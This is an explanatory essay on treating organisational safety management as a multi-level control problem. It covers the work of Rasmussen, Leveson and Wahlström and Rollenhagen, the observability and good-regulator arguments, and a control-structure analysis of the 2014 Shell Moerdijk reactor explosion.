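# Safety Management as a Multi-Level Control Problem: Feedback, Delay and Conflicting Goals in Organisations

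## Why safety is treated as a control problem with several levels

Safety management is the work of keeping a hazardous activity, such as running a chemical plant or a ferry line, from harming people, property or the environment. The people nearest the hazard do only part of this work. Managers plan their shifts, the company sets budgets and policy, regulators write rules for the industry, and legislators decide what regulators may demand. One school of safety research describes this arrangement in terms of control engineering, the field used to design thermostats and autopilots. In this view, each party monitors some process, compares its state with a desired state and acts to reduce the difference, and the activity stays safe only as long as their actions are compatible.

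Jens Rasmussen, a researcher at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, and his colleagues began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous process plants. Accident records then led them to study the plants' operators, later the planners and managers who shaped the operators' working conditions, and eventually the law. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) concluded that the models from each discipline helped in designing tools for individual workers and decision makers but did not add up to a model of the whole system. He proposed treating that system as one control structure. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000) followed with a book-length study, *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. Leveson (2004), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the idea to the design of machines and software in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*.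 In *Safety management*, Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014) drew on experience at the Swedish power company Vattenfall and returned to control theory to ask what successful control of safety requires.

### The loop in a water tank

The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a training handbook for nuclear facilities, uses the example of a storage tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. A sensor measures the water level. A control device compares the reading with the desired level, computes how far to open the supply valve, and adjusts it. Then the sensor measures again. If somebody downstream opens a tap and the water drops, the device lets more in, and it needs no information about who opened the tap or why.

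This cycle is a control loop, in which a controller acts on a process, observes the result and adjusts its next action. The control device is the controller, the tank with its water is the controlled process, and the tap is a disturbance. The sensor's reading is the feedback, the information the controller receives about the actual state of the process. Engineers call the water level the controlled variable because the loop is meant to hold it steady, and the inflow the manipulated variable because the controller changes it directly.

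In the handbook, an operator sets the desired water level beforehand and is not part of the loop. The device can hold the water at two metres, but it cannot determine whether two metres is the right height. Someone at a higher level makes that judgement, with other goals to weigh and other sources of information.

The textbook section *Open-Loop Control Systems* describes a similar tank where someone adjusts the inlet valve by hand at irregular intervals, without accurately measuring the level or the flows. The water stays within tolerable limits as long as the outflow is close to what that person expects. This is open-loop control, in which the controller acts on a plan instead of the feedback used in closed-loop control.

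Acting on a plan is sometimes sensible. According to Wahlström and Rollenhagen, the nuclear industry handled emergencies this way before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because an emergency calls for a fast and accurate response, and a response that engineers have calculated in advance will probably be better than an improvised one. But someone must have thought of the situation beforehand. Rasmussen finds the same trade-off in business. A firm that plans production centrally from last year's results treats departures from the plan as errors to remove, and revises the plan only when the planning period ends. This worked well in stable markets, but it copes only with disturbances the planners predicted. He contrasts it with just-in-time production, where output follows customers' orders as they arrive. The yearly revision is also feedback, though very slow, so for organisations the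 difference between acting on a plan and acting on feedback is one of degree.

### From the legislature to the hazardous process

Rasmussen draws the control of hazardous work as a stack of levels, with government at the top and the dangerous process at the bottom. Each level sets goals and limits for the one below and receives reports from it. A regulator therefore controls a set of companies, and a manager controls a group of staff. Only the staff act directly on the physical process.

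| Level | What it passes down | What comes up to it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Laws | Safety reviews, accident analyses |
| Regulators and associations | Regulations | Incident reports |
| Company | Company policy | Operations reviews |
| Management | Plans | Logs and work reports |
| Staff | Actions on the process | Observations and data |

Safety rules become more specific as they pass down from legislators to companies. Legislators care about safety, employment and the trade balance, and set general priorities among them in law. Authorities, industry associations and unions interpret the law for particular kinds of workplace and employee. Each company then has to fit the resulting rules to its own equipment and processes. Every step requires judgement because people add details of local conditions that the level above did not have.

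Rasmussen's diagram shows four outside pressures beside the stack of levels. He links fast technological change to the bottom level, where new equipment enters shipping, transport and manufacturing faster than management structures can adapt, and legislation adapts even more slowly. Competition pushes companies' decision makers toward short-term financial survival. The other two pressures, changes in political climate and public awareness and changes in competence and education, appear only as labels. The natural reading is that the political changes affect government and regulators, while the educational changes affect staff and their managers.

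Rasmussen prefers closed-loop control because of these pressures. He concedes that top-down rules may work in a stable society, where planners can analyse each task and write the right instruction for it. But when the equipment, the market and the workforce each change at their own pace, an instruction based on last year's analysis is open-loop control, because it does not adjust to these disturbances.

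Rasmussen also blames the academic division of labour for hiding the problem. Lawyers and political scientists study the top levels, management scholars and sociologists the middle, psychologists the operators, and engineers the equipment. Management research tends to compare organisations with little regard to what they do, treating the running of a hospital, a factory or a bank as the same profession. Rasmussen recalls a marine safety official who, after a Scandinavian ferry accident, suggested on television that safety at sea might decline because banks and investors were increasingly operating ships instead of shipping professionals. The anecdote proves nothing about ferries, but none of these disciplines alone would check whether the people who set limits for a crew understand what can sink the ship.

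### Accidents as chains of events

Investigators have more often explained an accident as a chain of events that begins when a part breaks or a person makes a mistake and ends in the loss. Prevention then means removing a link, or adding barriers so that several things must go wrong together. Leveson accepts that this works well for losses caused by broken physical components and for relatively simple systems. The dispute is over what it leaves out when many people in several organisations contributed to the outcome.

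Rasmussen begins by arguing that, in practice, nobody follows rules to the letter. Whoever writes an instruction usually has one task in mind and cannot foresee the circumstances of a particular day, whereas the worker has several tasks going at once. The job leaves open how and when to do things, and the worker decides by what gets the work done. Even nuclear power operators, whose work is highly constrained, repeatedly modify their instructions. Civil servants can achieve the effect of a strike by working strictly to rule. An investigator who looks for a broken rule after an accident will therefore find one, and would presumably have found one on an uneventful day as well. Accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases. If departures from the rules are as common as Rasmussen believes, that figure is weak evidence that they explain the accidents.

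Rasmussen also objects to the idea of a "root cause", the event that an inquiry picks out as the start of the trouble. He maps the decisions behind the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passenger numbers affected the ship's stability. Moving the ship to the Zeebrugge route changed the docking procedure, and operations managers were pushing to save time. People in different departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to run their own part cheaply, and from their own positions they could not judge how many of the ship's defences others had already weakened. After that, a single act could sink the ship. Rasmussen argues that if an extra precaution had prevented that act, another would very likely have triggered the accident later, because the same conditions would still have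 been in place.

That is a claim about what would have happened, and one accident cannot confirm it. Leveson's example of the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, is somewhat better evidence. The immediate trigger was the omission of a slip disk, a plate that isolates a pipe, during pipe washing. By then the plant had stopped refrigerating, postponed maintenance and cut its workforce, an example of drift, the gradual movement toward the limit of safe operation. A similar leak the year before had not been catastrophic. There had therefore been at least one other trigger, which is more support for the argument than most accident histories provide.

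Investigators can agree on the events in an accident but still explain the links between them differently. In 1995 an American Airlines crew near Cali, Colombia, asked for clearance to follow the Rozo approach, and a pilot then typed R into the flight computer instead of ROZO. R was the computer's code for a different radio beacon, and the aircraft turned toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations that fit these facts. They range from the captain skipping the usual cross-check, through charts and a computer that used different codes for the same beacon, to the lack of any worldwide standard for navigation databases. Choosing only one may reflect the investigators more than the crash, and Leveson argues that preventing similar accidents requires all seven.

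The control account only partly avoids this difficulty. An investigator who moves up from the cockpit to the airline, the chart maker and the standards body must also stop somewhere, and could in principle trace every accident to the legislature. But the investigator gains a fixed set of questions for each level: what limits the people there were supposed to enforce, how they tried to enforce them, and what they knew. The two approaches can also be combined. Leveson criticises Rasmussen and Svedung for still describing the events within and between their levels in a notation of chained causes and effects.

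### Why a reliable part may not be a safe one

An engineer who sees accidents as chains of events will try to make each part less likely to fail. In response, Leveson distinguishes reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a component will behave as specified, over time and under given conditions. One can establish it for a single valve, but one can't judge whether the valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to. Suppose a tank's supply valve always closes when the power fails. That is the right behaviour if the danger is an overflow of acid. If the tank feeds a cooling system, the same valve can cause a disaster while working just as reliably.

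Her main example is a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave its controls as they were and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and kept the water flowing at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

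No component failed, so more reliable components would not have prevented the release, which resulted from how correct behaviours combined. Leveson's remedy is a safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that must hold to prevent harm. Here, water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to enter the reactor, so the software must open the water valve first. The water must also flow fast enough, since a little was running on the day of the release. Duplicating parts, the usual way to improve reliability, can even add hazards. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem it detected came from the system that managed the duplication, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

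The people behind the Zeebrugge accident resemble the parts of that reactor. A department that fills its ships and keeps to its timetable is reliably doing what its managers ask, and an auditor who examined only that department could find little wrong.

### The argument in premises

Put as briefly as possible, the case for treating safety as control across several levels runs like this:

1. Harm follows when people lose control of a process that is capable of causing it.
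2. Several levels share the control of such a process, and most of them reach it only through the level below.
3. Each level acts on what it is told about the level below, which may differ from the actual state of the work.
4. Therefore safety depends on the links between the levels as well as on the people and equipment at each one.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Rasmussen states it for physical processes that injure people, contaminate the environment or destroy investments, and Leveson adds that lost or incorrect information can also cause serious damage. Premise 2 describes regulated industry accurately enough, but it would be a poor description of some other work, such as that of a self-employed roofer.

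The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Rasmussen states the principle behind it: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." This is plainly true of the tank, because its controller has only one sensor. But a plant manager can learn about problems without a reporting form, by walking the floor, overhearing complaints or noticing a smell. So the premise is strongest for the levels furthest from the work, such as a ministry or a head office in another country, and weaker for a supervisor who stands next to the machine.

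The conclusion is that the links are necessary, but it does not establish how much they matter compared with good equipment or skilled staff. A company with flawless reports could still lack the means to act on them or prefer a cheaper outcome, which is why Wahlström and Rollenhagen list knowing the state of the process as only one of four conditions for successful control. Analysts also cannot judge the links in general. Rasmussen insists that they take one kind of hazard at a time, identify everyone who controls it, and establish what each controller is trying to achieve, can do and can find out about the state of the work.

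## What a controller needs in order to keep a process safe

Wahlström and Rollenhagen derive their conditions from the idea of a state. The state of a process is everything about its present condition that affects what it will do next. Anyone who knew the state and all later control actions could work out the outputs that follow. For a tank, the water level is enough to describe the state. For a plant, the state includes pressures and temperatures, the condition of the equipment and, in their account, the competence and motivation of the staff. They divide the possible states into a safe region, an unsafe region and a region not yet known to be either. The controller must keep the process in the safe region and bring it back if it leaves.

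Both jobs depend on four conditions. Leveson takes a similar list from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

| Wahlström and Rollenhagen | Leveson, after Ashby | In the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| System model: a way to predict what an action will produce | The controller must be, or contain, a model of the system | More inflow raises the level |
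| Observability: the outputs reveal the state | The controller must be able to ascertain the state | The level sensor |
| Controllability: the available actions can bring the process to the desired state | The controller must be able to affect the state | The supply valve |
| Preference relation: a ranking of outcomes | The controller must have a goal or goals | Two metres is the right level |

The lists differ in how much they demand. A valve that admits only a trickle can affect the water level, which meets Ashby's condition, but it can't hold the level once somebody opens a large tap downstream. A preference relation also has to specify more than a goal does. The goal of two metres doesn't specify whether an overflow is worse than an empty tank, or how much wear on the valve is acceptable to avoid either. Wahlström and Rollenhagen suggest a simple preference relation for safety that attaches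 a very large penalty to leaving the safe region, with a margin because both predictions and estimates of the state are uncertain.

A controller with a sensible goal and the means to reach it can still do harm if its process model is wrong. *Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) discusses research on slips in 36 fast-food restaurants, 25 of which used floor cleaners containing enzymes that hot water deactivates. People generally believe that hotter water cleans better, and 62% of the employees using these cleaners reported mopping with warm or hot water. The researchers recommended, among other things, a dispenser that supplied only cold water, which would work whatever employees believed.

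The manager of a single restaurant would have had trouble discovering the mistake. Workers in the industry had about 4.1 falls per 100 full-time employees over two years, so a restaurant with 20 full-time employees would expect fewer than one fall on average over that period. If someone did fall, the manager could easily blame carelessness. The pattern appeared only when researchers pooled data from many restaurants.

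### Wear that leaves no trace in the output

Wahlström and Rollenhagen distinguish measurable states, which an instrument can read directly, from states that are only observable. Someone has to work these out from other outputs collected over time, using a procedure called a state estimator. This matters for safety barriers, such as seals and relief valves, because a plant may have no gauge for their wear.

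Suppose x₁ is the difference between a plant's daily output and its plan, in tonnes, and x₂ is the wear on a barrier, in millimetres. From one day to the next they change as follows:

x₁(tomorrow) = a·x₁(today) + c·x₂(today)

x₂(tomorrow) = d·x₂(today)

Here a is the share of today's difference that carries over to tomorrow, c is the effect of each millimetre of wear on output, and d is the factor by which wear grows. In matrix form A = [[a, c], [0, d]]. The plant measures only its output, so the measurement matrix is C = [1, 0]. The standard test for observability places C above the product CA, which turns today's state into tomorrow's reading:

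[C; CA] = [[1, 0], [a, c]], with determinant 1·c − 0·a = c

If c is not zero, two readings are enough to find both unknowns. Suppose a seal leaks product as it wears, with a = 0.8 and c = −0.5, and output is 10 tonnes below plan today and 9 tonnes below plan tomorrow. Carry-over accounts for 8 tonnes of tomorrow's shortfall (0.8 × 10), so wear accounts for the other tonne. Each millimetre of wear reduces output by half a tonne, so the seal has worn by 2 mm.

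If c is zero, no record, however long, will reveal the wear. For example, until a plant needs its relief valve, production figures are the same whether the valve is new or rusting shut. Somebody has to inspect the valve. In the algebra, an inspection adds a second row to C, which makes the wear known whatever the value of c.

The determinant shows only whether wear can be estimated, while the size of c affects how accurate the estimate is. If each output reading may be wrong by 0.1 tonne, the estimate of wear on the leaking seal may be wrong by 0.36 mm. With c = −0.01, the wear still passes the test, but the estimate could be wrong by 18 mm. The estimate also depends on having the right model. If output fell because a supplier delivered poor material, the same arithmetic would yield wear that did not exist.

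In control theory, part of the state can be unobservable if it decays to zero by itself, which in the example means that d lies between −1 and 1. Wear on a barrier doesn't repair itself, so d is at least 1 and the wear must be observable.

A controller also needs controllability, the ability to change the state of the process. A production manager who can change only the rate of output cannot influence the second equation, because wear there depends only on earlier wear. That manager might know the exact condition of the seal and still need someone else to replace it. Wahlström and Rollenhagen connect controllability with authority, arguing that an organisation that makes people responsible for a control task must also give them the power to carry it out.

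### Whether every controller needs a model

Ashby's law of requisite variety, from his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, sets a lower limit on how many responses a controller needs. Suppose D disturbances can strike a process, the controller has R responses, and under any one response different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then lead to a given outcome from only one disturbance, so at most R disturbances can end in that outcome. The controller therefore cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, at least 4 outcomes remain possible. To guarantee a single outcome, the controller would need 12 responses.

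The third assumption often fails in well-designed plants. An emergency shutdown can bring a plant to the same cold, idle state after many different faults, so one response handles them all. The law is therefore a fairly good argument for designing processes with a safe state to return to, rather than for writing a separate instruction for every conceivable fault.

A later theorem is the source of Leveson's condition that any controller must contain a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system in which events S occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator makes a response R, perhaps partly at random, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. They call the regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

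H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's response is a function of the system's event, R = h(S).

The proof first shows that an optimal regulator brings about only one outcome for each event. If a regulator sometimes brought about z₁ and sometimes z₂ in response to the same event, it could lower the entropy by slightly favouring whichever outcome was already more common overall, so it would not be optimal. If several responses to an event bring about the same outcome, the regulator can keep one and drop the others without changing the entropy. The remaining responses, one for each event, define the function h.

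Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because h maps the system's events to the regulator's actions. Although their title makes no exceptions, they concede that other regulators may be equally successful without being models, and describe these as unnecessarily complex.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth argues that the theorem's title claim, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, is false if modelling has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. Under the theorem's definition, any function from events to responses counts as a model, including one that copies its input to its output. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, which removes the difficulty the relief valve presents. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator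 Theorem* (2025) extends the result to regulators with imperfect knowledge.

Low entropy is also an inadequate measure of safety, because outcomes can be predictable and bad. A plant that burned down every time would have zero entropy. Conant and Ashby begin their paper with a set of good outcomes that regulation should ensure, but their theorem doesn't use that set.

Wentworth also proves a stronger result under narrower conditions. It applies to a regulator that makes the best possible decisions, receives information in stages, and keeps as little of the early information as those decisions allow. The later information determines which of a wide range of problems it has to solve. Such a regulator must store the equivalent of the probability of each state of the system, given what it has seen so far, which is recognisably a model. A manager who reads Monday's logs without knowing what they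 will have to decide on Thursday is in roughly this position, although no manager decides optimally or stores the least possible information.

Researchers have built many artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can always interpret an agent that succeeds at regulation as having a model. But that model may be trivial, which is how the paper accounts for the creatures that seem to have no model.

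None of this supports the claim that every controller must contain a model of the kind Leveson describes. She says this model must include the required relationships among the variables, their current values and the ways the process can change. Her better evidence comes from accidents and near misses in which the model was wrong. In one case, software raised an aircraft's landing gear because it did not register that the aircraft was on the ground. A dispenser that supplies only cold water does not need such a model, but a controller for a complicated and changing process probably does.

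Conant and Ashby's paper also distinguishes between responding to an error after it appears and responding to its cause beforehand, a distinction more useful for safety than the paper's theorem. If a cow's blood temperature falls, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but the temperature has to fall first. When ice-cold air passes over the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. A controller that responds only to errors can never remove them entirely. By the same reasoning, a safety department that acts only on injuries has to wait for them to happen. To act sooner, it has to know which conditions lead to injuries.

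### Adaptive, learning and hierarchical control

The relationship between causes and injuries changes as equipment ages and staff come and go, so a controller with fixed settings will slowly become wrong. Adaptive control adds a second loop that adjusts the controller itself. The simplest version switches between settings that engineers calculated in advance for different states of the process. A more elaborate version keeps re-estimating the model from the process's inputs and outputs, then recalculates the best controller. In the barrier example, it would keep revising a and c. Wahlström and Rollenhagen relate adaptive control to double-loop learning, a term the management theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön used for revising the assumptions behind one's actions as well as the actions themselves.

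A controller may have to disturb the process to learn about it. Flach and colleagues give the example of a driver who taps the brakes to find out whether they are wet. They see the same thing in the recovery of the Millstone nuclear power station in the United States, where employees were making about 50 safety allegations a year to the federal regulator. In 1996, after the regulator intervened, the owner brought in a new head of its nuclear programmes. When he disciplined the manager of the oversight department over long-standing problems, many employees took it as an attack on independent oversight. The new management was surprised, and learned from their reaction how little the staff trusted it. Flach and colleagues conclude that organisations have to make mistakes in order to learn from them. Management can partly reverse personnel decisions, and at Millstone two contractors who had lost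 their jobs after raising concerns were offered them back. The advice is therefore reasonable for personnel decisions, but much worse for operating the reactor.

Learning control changes the structure of the loop, for example by adding a sensor or moving a decision to a different department. An organisation may copy a structure from another company, draw on its own experience or proceed by trial and error. Wahlström and Rollenhagen recommend small steps in hazardous work because radical changes can bring new risks. Leveson's example of heart pacemakers shows why retuning the existing controls may not be enough. The designers assumed adult patients who would lie quietly in a doctor's office while someone programmed the device. When doctors began to implant pacemakers in children, that assumption no longer held, which undermined the hazard analysis based on it.

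In hierarchical control, a higher controller gives the lower ones their set points, settings and preference relations. Designers can then treat each subsystem as a separate task and leave coordination to the level above. Hierarchical control also suits processes with distinct modes of operation. When a critical component of a power plant fails, a higher controller can switch the plant into an emergency mode in which safety systems start and production has lower priority. The higher controller must meet the four conditions too, even when it controls a group of people.

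### A group that investigates events

Wahlström and Rollenhagen give the example of a company that sets up a small group to analyse incidents at its own plant and elsewhere, and to recommend changes. The group acts as a controller of the plant. Senior managers in turn control the group through audits and reviews. In this example, the values, motivation and competence of the group's members describe its state.

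Auditors use a very simple model of the group. They compare what members do with their written instructions and assume that a group that follows them is doing good work. Managers know more, since they see the quality of the reports, the resources the group has used and perhaps the performance of similar groups elsewhere. Even so, Wahlström and Rollenhagen find it "very doubtful" that anyone can observe the group's state as they have defined it. They suggest simplifying the model and adding interviews and surveys. The preference relation is also hard to define, because a good year depends on both the number and the quality of the group's investigations, and managers have to decide how to weigh one against the other.

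They argue that the controllability condition holds if reports are the group's main output, but that the group loses its purpose if the company files the reports and does nothing. This answer mixes two control loops. Managers need power over the group's staffing, training and instructions to improve the group, and the group needs somebody to act on its recommendations to improve the plant. The first loop can work perfectly while the second is broken. For example, a group could deliver 40 excellent reports a year and pass every audit without ever causing anyone to change a valve. Wahlström and Rollenhagen observe that organisations have often known before an accident about the deficiencies that an inquiry later named as its root causes. In such cases better investigation would have added little, and the company needed someone with the authority and budget to act.

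### Why meeting the conditions does not guarantee safety

Wahlström and Rollenhagen call their conditions necessary but do not claim they are sufficient, because one can always suppose some unknown sequence of events that would lead to an accident. The seal, for instance, is observable within a model with two variables. If a third process is corroding the pipe behind the seal, the controller can meet every condition in the model and still lose control of the plant. Wahlström and Rollenhagen hope to establish sufficient conditions for restricted parts of a system, where the list of relevant variables is short enough to check.

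Control can also fail for more ordinary reasons. A correct response can arrive too late, or two controllers can each meet the conditions but work against each other. Wahlström and Rollenhagen mention accidents that investigators attributed to a race between automatic and manual controls.

These conditions are necessary when control has to cope with disturbances nobody planned for, as in most hazardous industries, but not for all control. Open-loop control can work without observation while disturbances stay predictable, and the cold-water dispenser needs no model.

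These requirements are most useful for showing that a proposed form of control will not work. Wahlström and Rollenhagen apply them to safety culture, a term that came into use after the 1986 Chernobyl accident for the attitudes and habits that affect safety in an organisation. Accident inquiries often find that staff did not follow instructions and blame the culture, which suggests adding a control loop for culture. Wahlström and Rollenhagen think this may be futile. Few models connect culture with risk, and models that try to include everything are too complex to use in practice. Without a model, nobody can say which measurements reveal the state of the culture or which actions would improve it. An increase in deviations from procedure may only be normal variation, so regulators who treat it as evidence of a declining culture may be mistaken.

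The argument against treating culture as a single thing to be steered is persuasive, but it also counts against their own framework, which describes people by their values and motivation. These are not obviously easier to observe than culture. A narrower target may work better. At Millstone, the regulator required a workplace where employees could raise concerns without fear of retaliation and where management would respond. An outsider can at least ask who raised a concern, what happened to that person and what the company did about the concern.

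### Gödel, Turing and chaos

Wahlström and Rollenhagen support their doubts about prediction with three results from mathematics. One is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which they take to imply that any set of instructions either leaves some situations uncovered or contains conflicts. The theorem applies to formal systems that are consistent, have axioms that a computer could list, and are strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic. Any such system contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. A plant's operating manual is not a system of this kind. The single instruction "whatever happens, shut down" covers every situation and conflicts with nothing, although it would be dangerous for an aircraft in flight. Real manuals are incomplete because the people who write them cannot foresee everything, a conclusion that Rasmussen reached without using Gödel's theorem.

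Wahlström and Rollenhagen's use of Alan Turing's halting theorem has a similar problem. Turing proved that no single program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. They infer that nobody can predict whether a given algorithm will reach a given state, and that the only way to find out how a system behaves is to let it run. But the theorem only rules out a method that works for all programs, and engineers need answers about particular ones. A safety interlock whose behaviour depends only on ten on-off switches has 1,024 combinations, and a computer can check all of them before anyone installs it. The practical obstacle is the number of states in larger systems. A controller with 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, far too many to check one by one, though engineers can sometimes prove that a dangerous state is unreachable without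 checking every state.

Chaos theory is more relevant because it deals with physical processes. In a chaotic system, small errors in the initial state grow exponentially. If an error doubles every hour, an uncertainty of one millimetre becomes about a metre after ten hours, and measuring a thousand times more precisely extends useful prediction by only ten hours. However, Wahlström and Rollenhagen's point applies only if the system is chaotic in some part of its state space, and they offer no evidence that a power station or its management is. A chaotic process can also stay within known limits, in which case an engineer may be able to show, without predicting its path, that it never reaches the unsafe region.

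Their practical advice doesn't depend on any of the three. They recommend detailed models only for small parts of a system, where someone can check the model against the real equipment. A model of one cooling circuit, unlike a simulation of the whole organisation, can be tested by running the circuit. They also suggest giving each part its own protective controls, an arrangement known as polycentric control.

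## How limits pass down and reports come up

In 2004, Leveson published an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, an accident happens when controllers do not enforce a safety constraint, often because a controller's process model, its picture of the work, no longer matches the actual state of the work. The controllers, their instructions and their feedback channels make up the safety control structure.

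In Leveson's structure, as in Rasmussen's, each level limits what the one below may do and receives reports from it. Rasmussen's levels cover only operation. Leveson's structure also covers the development of equipment, as she explains in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* (2017). Designers have to tell the operating company what they assumed, for instance about maintenance, and the company has to tell the designers how the equipment behaves in use.

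Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include relief valves, company standards, government inspections and the values that colleagues share. She also holds that all accidents have the same root cause, a control structure that was inadequate to prevent them. No accident could count against this claim, because every accident is taken as proof that the control structure was inadequate. The claim is more useful as advice to investigators about where to look, and the methods built on it can be judged by what they find.

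### Four kinds of unsafe control action

A control action is anything a controller does to influence the process, from opening a valve to approving a budget. Leveson sorts unsafe control actions into four kinds.

| Kind | In machinery | In management |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The supply valve stays shut while a cooling tank runs dry | Nobody orders a laboratory test of a new raw material |
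| Given when unsafe | The valve opens although the tank is full | A manager assigns a hazardous job to a crew that has never done it |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | Catalyst enters a reactor before the cooling water | A manager lets contractors work beside a reactor on the day it restarts instead of the day after |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The valve opens at the right moment but stays open until the tank overflows | A supervisor watches a new crew for one shift when the job takes three |

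The kinds overlap. If a crew must wet a reactor's contents before heating them and starts heating too soon, one analyst might write "heated too early" and another "wetted too briefly". This is harmless if analysts use the list to prompt questions, but the number of entries would be a poor way to compare two plants.

For each unsafe action, the analyst then asks why it seemed right at the time. Leveson objects to reports that say an operator "failed", because the word assigns blame without explaining anything.

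### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, and a vessel connected to it exploded 20 seconds later. Debris landed 800 metres away, and burning catalyst pellets injured two people working nearby. Staff had just replaced the catalyst in the plant's Unit 4800 and were restarting the unit.

Leveson analysed the accident with CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), a method based on STAMP. The analyst starts with the physical process and moves up the control structure. At each level, the analyst sets out the controller's responsibilities, its unsafe actions, and the beliefs and circumstances behind them. The analyst then examines factors that affect several levels, such as poor communication and gradual change, and finally makes recommendations. Leveson relied on the Dutch Safety Board's 2015 report and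 had to guess at parts of Shell's organisation. Where the report gave no reason for a decision, she listed questions that investigators could have asked.

The unit had two reactors filled with catalyst pellets. To restart it, operators sprayed the pellets with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, using a flow of nitrogen to help spread it. They then heated the liquid and would later have added hydrogen. The ethylbenzene had to reach every pellet because it carried heat away. That evening, parts of the second reactor stayed dry. The ethylbenzene began to react with the catalyst, the dry pellets overheated, and further reactions produced gas faster than the unit could release it.

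**Physical design.** The plant's designers, in the Shell division now called Shell Projects and Technology, believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst. A 1977 test had shown this at up to 130°C with the catalyst then in use. They estimated that even a runaway, a reaction that accelerates because of its own heat, would reach only about 74°C and a few bar of pressure. They had no test of the newer catalysts under restart conditions. Shell had compared three catalysts in 1999 and 2000, but without ethylbenzene and mainly for normal production.

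The designers therefore installed too few temperature sensors to detect a local hot spot, and relief valves that could not handle a rapid rise in pressure. An operator had to switch on the emergency system, which took half an hour to lower the pressure. On the night of the accident the pressure rose from 7 bar to at least 93 bar within about two minutes.

Leveson stresses that no physical control failed until the vessels gave way. At 22:16 a protective device closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, because the liquid level was too high and liquid must not enter the flare. The device worked as designed, but this trapped the gas. However, the control computer had reset the system after the first such alarm that night but not after the second, and the Safety Board could not explain why. An ordinary software fault may therefore have contributed, alongside the design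 flaws.

**Operators and automatic control.** The panel operator and his team leader knew the unit well in normal production, but neither had restarted it after a catalyst change, which happens only once every three or four years. They believed that heating was harmless and that alarms and pressure swings were normal during a restart. Their screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising, and no sensor detected the hot spots. The automatic control system gave them little help because it was configured for normal production, so they ran most of the controls by hand.

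The operator began heating at 20:56, after circulating the liquid for about 45 minutes. At 21:28 he added more heat because he thought the unit was warming too slowly. Nobody reopened the line to the flare after it closed at 22:16. The temperature alarm sounded only 23 seconds before the explosion.

Shell taught its operators to stabilise, slow down and stop a process that went outside its limits, but the instructions for this restart left out critical limits or gave them wrongly. Operators were also allowed to let a process stay outside its limits during a restart if they understood why it was there and judged it safe, but nobody had given this crew the knowledge they needed to make that judgement well.

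**Company management.** Safety staff and managers at Moerdijk believed that ethylbenzene was harmless, and their safety studies did little to test this. A 1997 review covered production and the later hydrogen step but left out heating. The plant's main safety report, in 2000, omitted Unit 4800 because it ranked as a low risk. Later risk analyses also left the unit out, which gave managers the impression that it was safe. A 2011 study used specialist literature that described reactions between many hydrocarbons and chromium oxide, an ingredient of the catalyst, but the analysts never asked whether ethylbenzene might react with it.

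In the same year, the manufacturer changed its production process, and the catalyst then contained considerably more of a reactive form of chromium. The manufacturer did not point this out to Shell because the product still met the agreed specification, although a reader could have deduced the change from the safety data sheet. When staff at Moerdijk screened the new catalyst for risks in 2014, they assumed that it had the same properties as the old one and ran no laboratory tests.

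The feedback managers did receive was reassuring. They judged process safety mainly by the number of leaks, which was falling, and audits had found none of these problems. They assigned the restart to a crew without the experience the plant's own safety report required, and allowed contractors to work opposite the unit. According to KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institute, Shell safety engineer Marion den Hollander later told a meeting that one lesson was to let outsiders help review the programme of experiments. Outsiders would have had less reason to take a belief from 1977 for granted.

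**Government.** Dutch inspectors believed Moerdijk was a well-run site. It ranked highest for risk among the 72 companies in its province under the major-accident rules, but it also scored well for safety management. Inspectors checked whether a company had suitable procedures and whether staff seemed to follow them, and otherwise relied on the company to find its own deeper problems. They lacked an independent view of the most hazardous work. A good score could also lead to fewer inspections, making it less likely that inspectors would discover the score was wrong.

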